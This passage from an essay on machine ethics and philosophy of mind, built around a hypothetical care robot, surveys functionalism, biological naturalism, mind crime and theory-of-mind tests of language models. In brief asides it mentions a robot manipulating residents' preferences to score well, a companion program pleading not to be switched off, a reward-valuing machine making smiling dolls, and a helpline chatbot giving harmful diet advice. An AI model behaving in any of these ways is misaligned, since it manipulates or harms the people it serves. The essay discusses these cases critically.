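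The robot could handle the uncertainty by weighting each being's welfare by the probability that it is sentient. But if it gives snails a 10% chance of being sentient, a thousand snails count for as much as a hundred beings that are certainly sentient, unless it also assumes that snails feel less intensely. That assumption requires another comparison between minds, which is much harder than comparing Ruth with John.

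### Are preferences the right target?

These difficulties have led some researchers to question whether machines should aim to satisfy preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise four assumptions that they call *preferentist*:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility.
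3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Against the first, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common measure. Someone deciding between a job abroad and caring for her father may think neither option is better, without thinking them exactly equal. A utility function has to rank one above the other or call them equal. Against the second, they argue that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, and that the theory sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so a sadist with consistent preferences would satisfy it.

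They argue that the other two assumptions fail partly because preferences change over time and between situations, so it is unclear which ones a machine should satisfy. Combined preferences may also differ from combined welfare, and adding preferences up gives people a reason to exaggerate. For example, John could get the quiet he wants by claiming that music is torture.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences form partly through interaction with the machine. If the only test is whether a system satisfies expressed preferences, one that gets compliance by shaping what people want can score at least as well as one that respects their choices. For example, a robot could earn a perfect score by persuading every resident to want only what it already provides.

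Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For other tasks, they propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that the people concerned would negotiate. A care robot's standards might be to relieve severe pain first, never deceive residents, accept informed refusals and share the lounge fairly. It wouldn't hint at cancer to make news of a sprain more welcome, and it could decide that Ruth and John should take turns without a common unit for comparing their welfare.

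Defenders of preferences could reply that people would agree to these standards only because they want what the standards protect. This is partly true, but negotiating a rule is different from adding up desires. When they negotiate, John has to give reasons that Ruth can accept, and his claim to feel ten times as strongly as she does is a weak one.

A more serious objection is that the standards of a role can be bad. Many doctors once thought it good practice to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. One reason to change that standard was that patients wanted to know. A machine that followed the standard without any independent information about what patients wanted, or what was good for them, would also have hidden the diagnosis.

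A robot that follows role standards still has to understand people. It has to compare pains in order to relieve severe pain first, and it has to know what the patient understood before it can accept a refusal as informed. Some of those affected also can't take part in the negotiation. Somebody has to speak for the baby, the resident with dementia and the cat, and judge what is good for them.

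## Can mental states be reduced to computation, and does machine ethics need them to be?

A care robot might store Ruth's pain as a number and Sally's false belief as a sentence. Computationalists think Ruth's and Sally's minds are also computing systems. If they are right, a program could in principle have a pain as well as a record of one. The pain would matter a good deal to the program, but it is less clear that this possibility matters to anyone building a care robot.

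### Roles and mental sentences

Functionalists define a pain or a thought by its role rather than by what it is made of. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue against philosophers who identified mental states with brain states. For example, a silicon-based Martian might feel pain without having anything like a human brain. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

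Functionalism doesn't imply that a mental state's role is computational. The governor of a steam engine, for example, keeps the speed steady with two swinging weights and a valve, without calculating anything. *Computational functionalism* is therefore a further claim. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defines it as the view that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness.

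Putnam first identified each mental state with a single state of an abstract machine. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected that such a machine has finitely many states, while there seems to be no limit to the thoughts a person could have. Putnam's theory also left it a mystery why anyone who can think that Anne deceived Sally can also think that Sally deceived Anne. Fodor's language of thought solves both problems, because a few mental words can combine into any number of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives his account of belief, which comes to this:

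X believes that p if and only if X's "belief box" contains a mental representation that means that p.

A mental sentence is in the belief box if it does what beliefs do, such as serving as a premise in reasoning and combining with desires to cause action. The box isn't a place in the brain. Sally has TOY IN BASKET in her belief box and I HAVE THE TOY in her desire box, and together they cause her to go to the basket. On the usual version of the theory, the computations depend only on the form of the mental words and how they are arranged, so a machine could carry them out. But the definition also requires the mental sentence S to *mean* that the toy is in the basket, and the form of a word doesn't explain what it means.

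### Dennett's chess program

Daniel Dennett thinks that to have beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing them, so a belief needn't correspond to any stored sentence. To predict what Ruth will do, we assume that she is rational, work out what she ought to believe given what she has seen and what she ought to want given her needs, and expect her to act accordingly. If such predictions are reliable enough, then on Dennett's view she has those beliefs and desires.

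Dennett's best-known objection to Fodor concerns a chess program. The designer of a rival program told Dennett that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful because an opponent can count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program is equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

Fodor replied that a system has to represent what it consults, but not every rule it follows. The chess program consults the positions of the pieces but never a rule about queens. He made a similar exception for beliefs that are not in use. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but they probably hadn't stored a sentence saying so before being asked. These replies protect Fodor's theory by making it cover less of what we ordinarily call belief. A resident may plan her evenings around the staff coming when she calls, without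 ever having consciously thought that they will. A robot has to take that belief into account whether or not her mind stores it as a sentence.

Like functionalism, Dennett's view rules out the "reversed" Ruth, who wants coffee and always takes tea. But its standard for having beliefs seems too weak. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. We could predict it well by treating it as a believer, though it doesn't seem to understand what is said. Nobody could build this machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but the example still suggests that having beliefs depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

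### Minds that need bodies

John Searle agreed that internal processes matter, but he thought the relevant ones are biological. He held that brains produce minds much as stomachs digest food, and that running a program is not enough to do either. Seth defends a version of this *biological naturalism* on which only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth points out that engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. Evolution had no reason to do this. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear away their own metabolic waste, so a silicon part could perfectly replace one only if it had a metabolism too. A program also stays the same whether each step takes a microsecond or a million years, while a living body has to keep itself going all the time. Seth thinks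 emotions and moods are the brain's best guesses about the condition of the body it has to keep alive.

Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. One of his reasons is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak evidence, since until recently nothing nonliving was a serious candidate for consciousness. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

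But Seth can cast doubt on conscious software even if biological naturalism is false. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, on his account, it is very likely enough that computational functionalism is false. Both views could be false, because consciousness might depend on something that is neither computation nor life.

### The room and the dictionary

In his most famous argument, from 1980, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the characters with those in the book, follows the rules and passes out answers that Chinese speakers find good. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers.

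The usual reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. But if the memorised program did create a second mind, there is no reason to expect Searle to know what that mind was thinking. The example also relies on our picturing a man with a book, when in any real version he would need centuries to produce each answer. The Chinese room shows that good answers alone don't explain where meaning comes from, but it doesn't prove that programs can't understand.

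In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols. He called this the *symbol grounding problem* and proposed to solve it by tying some basic symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

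Searle thought cameras wouldn't give the room understanding, since they would only send in more symbols. Harnad's supporters can answer that a symbol gets its meaning from its connection with things outside, and that the man in the room is in the wrong place to notice the connection. This seems right for cups and zebras, but it is less clear for the words a care robot most needs. A robot can connect "wince" to what its cameras detect, but it can't do the same with "pain", since nobody else can see Ruth's pain. If understanding the word requires having felt pain, the robot will never understand it. But if knowing what causes pain, what pain makes people do and what relieves it is enough, the robot can learn the word much as people learn "radioactive", from instruments and a theory.

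The robot may work without an answer to this question. If its record RUTH IN PAIN reliably appears when Ruth is in pain and makes the robot fetch a nurse, the record is useful even if only the nurse understands it. The record's meaning comes from the designers, who will have to keep checking that it still appears when she is in pain, because a robot that doesn't understand the word "pain" can't detect when the record starts to track something else, such as noise.

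### Beliefs come in bundles

Fodor's account seems to imply that each belief could be stored separately. The philosopher W. V. Quine, however, argued that we test whole sets of beliefs against experience. Suppose Ruth believes that her daughter visits on Sundays, but nobody comes on what she thinks is a Sunday. She could give up the belief, or conclude that it is Saturday or that the staff turned her daughter away. No single pattern of behaviour follows from the belief, because what she does also depends on everything else she thinks.

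Donald Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that no strict laws could connect mental states with physical ones. He argued that we can't credit someone with one belief unless we credit her with many others, and that we have to interpret her so that most of them make sense together. Nothing in physics, he thought, corresponds to this requirement.

The philosopher Stephen Stich described an elderly woman, Mrs T, who was losing her memory. She could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but she no longer knew whether he was dead, so it is hard to say whether she still believed he had been assassinated. A robot that recorded her words accurately and stored them as one of her beliefs might therefore be wrong about what she believed.

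These arguments threaten reduction in two ways. If a belief's content depends on *all* of a person's other beliefs, no two people ever believe the same thing, and psychology can't generalise about them. Fodor replied by tying the meaning of a mental word to whatever it stands for in the world. On his view, Ruth and the nurse are thinking about the same daughter, however much they disagree about other things. His reply works less well for a concept like assassination, which nobody can grasp without knowing that it involves death. But people can also share beliefs approximately, which is enough for most purposes.

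The other threat is that no belief could be identified with a single machine state. Functionalists can largely accept this. Behaviourism tried to match each mental state with its own pattern of behaviour, and functionalists rejected it partly because behaviour nearly always results from several mental states working together. They define beliefs and desires by their relations to one another, so they expect them to occur in groups. Davidson's argument is about strict laws, which a care robot doesn't need. It only has to predict that Ruth will probably be upset if nobody comes on Sunday.

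Fodor himself came to doubt that computation could explain how people revise their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a Turing-style computation responds only to the parts of a representation and their arrangement, whereas the relevance of a new fact, or the simplicity of an explanation, depends on how it fits with everything else a person believes. Some critics reply that computations can be sensitive to relevance and simplicity, and others that people mostly rely on rough local shortcuts. Language models have since made the first reply more plausible because they routinely draw on relevant background knowledge, though they don't show that brains do it in the same way.

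### What a description might leave out

A complete functional description of Ruth's toothache would list what causes it, what it makes her do, and how it affects her other thoughts. But that list might not explain why the toothache hurts. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that there is "something it is like" to be conscious, and a description of what a system does might leave that out.

The best-known reply is a thought experiment popularized by the philosopher David Chalmers. Ruth has a toothache, and surgeons replace her neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Replacing one neuron surely wouldn't end her pain. At the end she has a silicon brain, and she still holds her jaw and asks for the dentist. If the pain has gone, either it vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or it faded while she kept complaining as much as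 ever. Both seem absurd, so the silicon Ruth probably feels pain too.

Block objects that this assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, it would change during the operation, and Ruth needn't notice, since people don't always notice changes in their experience. Seth doubts that the operation is possible. Besides the neurons that clear away waste, he cites nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes. Silicon replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. If the parts don't match exactly, Ruth's behaviour may change as well, in which case the puzzle no longer arises.

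Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, reply by asking what biology is supposed to add. Biology might matter for its own sake, even if a machine could process information in all the same ways. In that case the silicon Ruth would pass every test the original did, and no experiment could show that she had stopped feeling. They mention a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the visual part of the brain through implanted electrodes. Anyone who thinks biology matters for its own sake has to wonder whether the patient really saw anything, with no way to find out.

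Alternatively, biology might matter because it allows processing that machines can't do. Scientists can test that claim, but its defenders have to find a feature that is both unique to living things and crucial to consciousness, and so far nobody has. If somebody did, that would be compatible with functionalism, since consciousness would still depend on what the brain does.

This is a good argument about where the evidence could come from, and it means that an engineer waiting for proof that silicon can't feel may never get it. It doesn't refute the untestable view, which Klatzmann and Doerig accept could in principle be true.

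### The forecast and the storm

Someone can build a mind model without settling any of these disputes. Searle and Seth both argue against conscious software by pointing out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Their comparison also shows that forecasters can model a storm without assuming that it is a computation. Similarly, a robot can model Ruth's beliefs and moods whether her mind is a program, a biological process or an immaterial soul, as long as her mind follows patterns that the robot can learn.

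Defenders of computationalism have a fair answer to the comparison with a simulated storm. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* includes the counterexample of a simulated calculator, which really does add. If thinking is more like adding than like raining, a simulated thinker thinks. These two examples don't settle which of them a mind resembles. But a simulation can forecast what either a storm or a calculator will do, and the care robot needs only that ability to forecast.

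Klatzmann and Doerig argue that a computer could model the brain much as it models the weather. Brain activity is continuous and may be chaotic, like the weather. Tiny differences in a chaotic system grow into large ones, and a digital computer has to round its numbers off, so it can't follow the system's exact path for long. But it can still capture how hurricanes form, how big they get and how fast they move. Similarly, the robot can't predict which words Ruth will use when her daughter cancels, but it doesn't need to.

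### Perfect predictions and missed pain

A more serious worry about the comparison with forecasting is that a model might predict all of a person's behaviour correctly and still leave out that she is suffering. Nothing is bad for a storm, so a forecast that gets the wind and rain right leaves out nothing comparable.

During surgery, anaesthetists often give a drug that paralyses the muscles, and very occasionally the patient wakes up and can't move. A model that predicted she would lie still would be right throughout, even while she was in agony. Doctors know about these cases because some patients describe them afterwards.

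Computationalism wouldn't have helped. The model failed because it had too little information, and its designers could improve it by adding earlier patients' reports and measurements of her brain activity. They would also have to design it to detect pain, because a system that only has to predict movement doesn't need to represent pain that causes no movement.

The silicon Ruth is a different problem, because if she no longer feels pain but behaves and reports exactly as before, no further information about what she does will reveal the change. Computational functionalism holds that she still feels pain if the right computations are still going on. But this assumes the point in dispute, and a biological naturalist can assume the opposite.

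So a machine that looks after people needs a principle that connects what it can detect with what they feel. For ordinary residents, this principle can be modest, for example that creatures with similar bodies and brains, in similar situations, have similar feelings. Computationalists, biological naturalists and nearly everyone else can accept that. They disagree only about creatures built very differently from us.

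### Two authors who start from the mind

Some authors do begin machine ethics with a theory of what minds are. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argues that theories of ethics have always depended on theories of mind, and offers a theory of mind based on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to repeat whatever brings it reward. In this theory, a mind is mainly a set of such processes. Each has a reward, inputs, outputs, a way of learning that includes a simulation of the world, and a discount rate that determines how much less a reward counts the later it comes.

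Hibbard argues that if physical brains did not explain minds, the detailed correlations between them would be an absurd coincidence. But someone who believes in souls could explain the correlations by saying that the soul and the brain affect each other. The correlations also don't show that the brain works by computing.

His practical advice is that machines should value everyone's long-term life satisfaction, which they would learn to recognise from how people express it. What a machine does then depends on the discount rate. Suppose some sweets would give Ruth 3 units of pleasure today and cause her 1 unit of discomfort on each of the next five days. If each day's delay halves the weight of a feeling, the discomfort counts for about 0.97, and the robot hands over the sweets. If each day's delay reduces the weight by only a tenth, the discomfort counts for about 3.69, and the robot suggests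 something else. But this advice is about what to value, and someone who thought that Ruth's satisfaction belonged to an immortal soul could follow it too.

Critics told Hibbard that a machine which valued expressions of happiness would fill the world with smiling dolls. He replied that it is absurd to think people could recognise humans and their happiness better than a super-intelligent machine. His reply misses the danger that the machine might recognise that dolls aren't happy and still make them, if its designers had taught it to value smiles.

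Davenport starts from computationalism and concludes that moral behaviour is concerned only with the well-being of a social group, whatever its members are made of. Davenport thinks that whether artificial agents would have conscious feelings "may not matter too much", because we can never really know another's mental state and only the resulting interaction counts. Whether an agent must feel anything to act morally is disputed, but whether a robot has feelings surely matters to how others should treat it.

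### When software might count

The care home's tablets run a companion program that chats with the residents. When Ruth goes to switch it off, it responds with pleas to be left on. These pleas are poor evidence of distress, because the program was trained on human writing. In this case the care robot, or whoever writes its rules, does need a view about how computation relates to feeling, because the program has nothing like Ruth's body or brain.

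If computational functionalism is true, the answer depends on which computations the tablet is running. If Seth is right, no program on an ordinary digital computer is likely to feel anything. He doesn't rule out feeling in other kinds of machine, and worries more about brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. Hibbard's theory that minds mainly consist of processes that learn from reward has the awkward consequence that his own machines, which are made of such processes, would seem to be minds. He accepts that society should provide for the happiness of intelligent machines, but thinks all they should need is the fulfilment of serving humans well.

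Computational functionalists also have to say when something is running a computation. Searle claimed that the molecules in a wall move in so many patterns that some pattern matches the steps of any given program. If so, and if running the right program is enough for pain, a wall may be in pain. Most computationalists reply that to run a program, the wall would also have to go through different steps if the input were different, as a real computer would. This answer is convincing for walls, and it implies that a recording of a suffering program's steps needn't suffer either.

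Mistakes in either direction would be harmful. Seth warns that conscious machines could bring new suffering on an enormous scale, but also that granting rights to machines that feel nothing would needlessly limit our ability to switch them off. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Block sees a tension in which giving more weight to what a system does strengthens the case that AI is conscious, while giving more weight to the underlying biological mechanisms strengthens the case for simple animals. A designer who picks a theory of consciousness may therefore be favoring either machines or simple animals.

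*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes uncertainty about whether computation can give rise to consciousness as widely acknowledged, so it would be rash to build either answer into the robot. Weighting each being by the chance that it can feel has the problem that large numbers of snails would receive a great deal of weight. The problem is worse for software, because the company that sells the companion program can make a thousand more copies overnight.

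### When a model might be a person

The doctrine also matters for the mind model itself, because if the right computation is enough for a mind, a sufficiently detailed model of Ruth might be a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised this problem in his 2008 essay "Nonperson Predicates". A powerful system trying to predict people as well as it could might consider many hypotheses about what they are like, some detailed enough to be people themselves, and delete each one as soon as its predictions failed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls wrongs of this kind *mind crime*. One of his examples is a machine that creates conscious simulations to study human psychology, experiments on them and then destroys them.

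Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that wouldn't require anyone to define a person first. It would return either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It must never return "definitely not a person" for a person, but it may return "don't know" for any number of things that aren't people. A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless, so the difficulty is finding one that can rule out personhood in models good enough to work with. Several partial tests would do, since a model is safe to run if any one of them shows that it isn't a person.

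Some of the mind models that researchers have built would surely pass a test of this kind, because a table of where each resident last saw her glasses isn't a person, and neither is a program that compares 24 arrangements of food carts. A neuron-by-neuron copy of Ruth's brain shouldn't pass. Nobody knows whether the wide range of models between these extremes should pass.

Seth would not be troubled by the copy. He points out that hoping to recreate a conscious mind by simulating a brain already assumes computational functionalism, and he thinks such a simulation is no more likely to produce a mind than the Met Office's computers are to produce a hailstorm. If he is right, mind crime can't happen on ordinary computers, but otherwise making simulations of people more accurate could be morally dangerous. Suppose Ruth's daughter has died, and a very capable robot wants to find the gentlest way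 to tell her. It runs a thousand detailed simulations of Ruth and breaks the news to each in a different way. The robot can then tell the real Ruth as kindly as possible, but a thousand simulated Ruths, who might also suffer, have already been told in worse ways.

Designers can avoid most of this risk without deciding who is right. A robot can learn from nurses and bereaved people that bad news is easier to take sitting down and from someone familiar. It doesn't need to model every neuron to do this, just as forecasters don't need to track every molecule of air. The risk is greater for designs that predict people by simulating them, because they run something like the other person's thinking. Today's examples use only a few rules and are far too simple to worry about. But a designer who replaced those rules with a detailed copy of someone's mind, to improve the predictions, would have to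 ask whether the copy had mental states of its own.

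## Do language models represent other minds?

Language models have no part designed to represent beliefs, whereas the robot Leonardo was designed to keep a copy of its belief system for each person. A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, and then usually gets further training in following instructions. But stories, letters and news reports are full of people acting on mistaken beliefs, and keeping track of what Sally saw helps to predict the word after "Sally came back and looked in the". If models picked up mindreading this way, designers would have less reason to build an explicit mind model, though they would also find it harder to tell whether the machine has one.

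### The bag of popcorn

The first results came from *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), which gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, about the level of a child of three and a half, and the January 2022 version solved 70%, like a six-year-old. Its successor, davinci-003, solved 93%, the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

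Kosinski then made the test much stricter. In the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), each task also included three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. Davinci-003 solved only 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, again matching six-year-olds. Even a model that got each story right 82% of the time would solve only about 20% of the tasks if its errors were independent (0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20). But this rule fails a program that always names the place where the object started, which would pass every false-belief story without tracking what anyone saw.

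In another standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside and reads the label, so Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story to make the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it contained chocolate. Ullman argued that researchers should be sceptical by default, and that failures like this should count for more than a high average score.

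The model may have misunderstood what transparent plastic implies rather than what Sam believes. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story in small steps and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). People find the altered stories hard too. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested 757 people on such alterations, and they failed on half of them. The models still did significantly worse than the people (Hu, Sosa and Ullman 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*).

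Strachan and colleagues also compared three models with people on a wider set of tests, and wrote new items in case the published ones were in the models' training data. The models and the people almost all passed the false-belief test. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and taking hints, but worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it answered that the story didn't make this clear, but the expected answer was no.

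Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now got every item right, so it could make the inference but had been reluctant to commit to it. LLaMA2-70B beat people on the original faux pas test, but further tests suggested that its success came from a bias towards assuming ignorance. A model's answers, right or wrong, may therefore not show whether it can infer what someone knows.

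### Playing against an opponent

Games are a harder test than questions about Lisa because the model has to interact with another player and act on its inferences. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices and took into account how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

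| Player | Average payoff per round | Payoff when asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

Without any prompting, GPT-5 did about as well as people, and GPT-4.1 did so once it had to predict the employer's choices. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95% of rounds and DeepSeek in about 99%, which an employer that adapts can easily exploit. Gemini earned more when it made predictions, even though they were wrong more often than a coin toss would have been, so its improvement can't have come from predicting the employer's choices accurately. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by breaking a habit of repeating the same choice.

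The researchers also used rock-paper-scissors, with three opponents that ranged from one that didn't model the player to one that took into account what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But the comparison favoured GPT-5, which could see a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds.

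Smaller models did badly in a cooperative game that Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two players, both language models, each have a profession and see the same four words. They have to choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a cook, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "basil" and "house". The best choice depends on what each knows:

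- If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "basil", which suits both.
- If only the cook knows, the cook should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of ovens.
- If neither knows, they should choose "house", an ordinary word that favours neither profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. When only one player knew, most of the 13 other models succeeded 20% to 30% of the time, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. They failed mainly because the informed player ignored how little the other one knew. When neither player knew, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt. Its lead may be slightly exaggerated because the researchers also used it to generate the professions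 and words.

Models that handle simple stories can also fail on complicated ones. Melanie Sclar and her colleagues generated stories in which people come and go, talk to each other and move things around, and selected the ones models did worst on. GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). These stories are more like life in a care home than the Sally-Anne story is. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

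### What the tests measure

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of mindreading in language models are "broken" because they measure only *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do. They think researchers should measure *functional theory of mind*, the ability to respond well to what others do. Their measure is *regret*, the reward a player misses by not making the best response:

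regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward in round t for the best possible play, and rₜ is the reward the player actually got.

Riemer and colleagues tested this with an opponent that plays the same move in all 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response wins every round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round |
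|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.07 |

LLaMA-2 predicted nearly every move but played almost as badly as if it had chosen at random. The later LLaMA-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt stated what the opponent was about to do. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, played very well but predicted poorly. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to its moves, so reasoning only partly solved the problem of poor play.

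These models are old, and GPT-5's results show that a stronger model can adapt to a more demanding opponent. The distinction still matters, because a model that predicts well may still respond poorly. Hu and colleagues mention a similar finding that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track what characters in stories believed but struggled to work out what to do about it. *DialToM* (2026), a test based on dialogues, therefore separates questions about what has happened in a conversation from questions about where it will go next.

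Riemer and colleagues also argue that functional theory of mind doesn't require an explicit mind model, since a system without one can in principle produce all the same behaviour. This seems right, but it leaves open how much experience such a system would need to cover every way Sally might find out that her toy has moved.

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to an ambiguity. Some researchers want to know whether models reach the same conclusions about mental states as people do, while others want to know whether models use the same computation to reach them. In Hu and colleagues' analogy, a program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, unless a pair of numbers is missing from the table. If engineers add every pair the program gets wrong, its score will rise but its method will stay the same. Hu and colleagues call this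 *training away* a test and warn that it can happen with commercial models, because companies may update them using the questions that researchers have typed in.

Models can also pass these tests by using irrelevant clues. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one, as psychologists who study animals do. But harder tests bring their own problems, as the transparent bag did. Even a harmless detail can mislead. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label, since there seems to be no other reason to mention it.

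The computation matters to anyone building a care robot mainly because it affects how the robot behaves in new situations. The robot will meet cases that no test covered, where a stored table of answers would be useless.

False-belief tests also leave out much of what a carer needs. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests cover reasoning about beliefs but not understanding feelings or using either to guide behaviour. It describes Tessa, a helpline chatbot for people with eating disorders, which its operators withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight and cutting calories. A chatbot could pass every version of the Sally-Anne test and still give such advice.

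### Finding a belief inside a model

Researchers can also look inside models whose workings are public. A language model processes text in many layers, each with components called *attention heads* that bring in information from earlier in the text. The heads' activity is a long list of numbers, and researchers can train a simple program called a *probe* to extract information from it, such as where a character thinks the chocolate is.

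Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, as the models processed false-belief stories. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could decode the character's belief and the true state of affairs separately, so the models had information about both. Belief representations were better in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

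A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe might also be detecting something that merely accompanies the belief, such as which location the story mentioned first. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for it to detect. To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's answer changes.

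In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced how a model connects a character with what that character saw. They call the mechanism a *lookback*. As Sahin and colleagues explain, the model puts one copy of an identifier next to a stored piece of information and another where it will need that information in the text. Attention heads then match the two copies and fetch the information. Another signal, which depends on whether one character can see what another does, controls whether the model adds a change to the first character's beliefs. In Sally's case, it would keep the toy's new location out of her beliefs because she was out of the room.

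Sahin and colleagues asked whether this kind of machinery is specific to minds. They gave Qwen2.5-14B three kinds of problem with the same structure. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves to Juniper Lane after she leaves. In another, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The third is computer code in which one list changes and another either keeps its old values or changes with it. In each case, the model has to determine whether a record is out of date.

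The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a matching problem, and measured how much this pushed the model towards a different answer. One group of heads, in the middle layers, responded to whether the record was out of date. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads detected outdated records in all three kinds of problem, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. The researchers also extracted the "out of date" signal from the photograph problems and added it to problems about beliefs. It shifted the model's scores for possible answers by 23.2, slightly more than the signal from the belief problems (20.9) and more than the signal from computer code (15.6).

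This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because the researchers intervened and the answers changed. It suggests that a machine can pass a false-belief task without any components used only to represent minds. People seem to be different, because the right temporoparietal junction, the brain region that researchers disrupted in the experiments on moral judgement, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. However, Sahin and colleagues studied only two models and simple stories, and they don't rule out that the models also have parts specific to beliefs. An outdated photograph is a good stand-in for Sally's belief about her toy, but it has no desires and can't jump to conclusions or lie. The researchers also didn't test whether the same heads help a model to infer desires or intentions.

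### Too charitable to Dr Bauer

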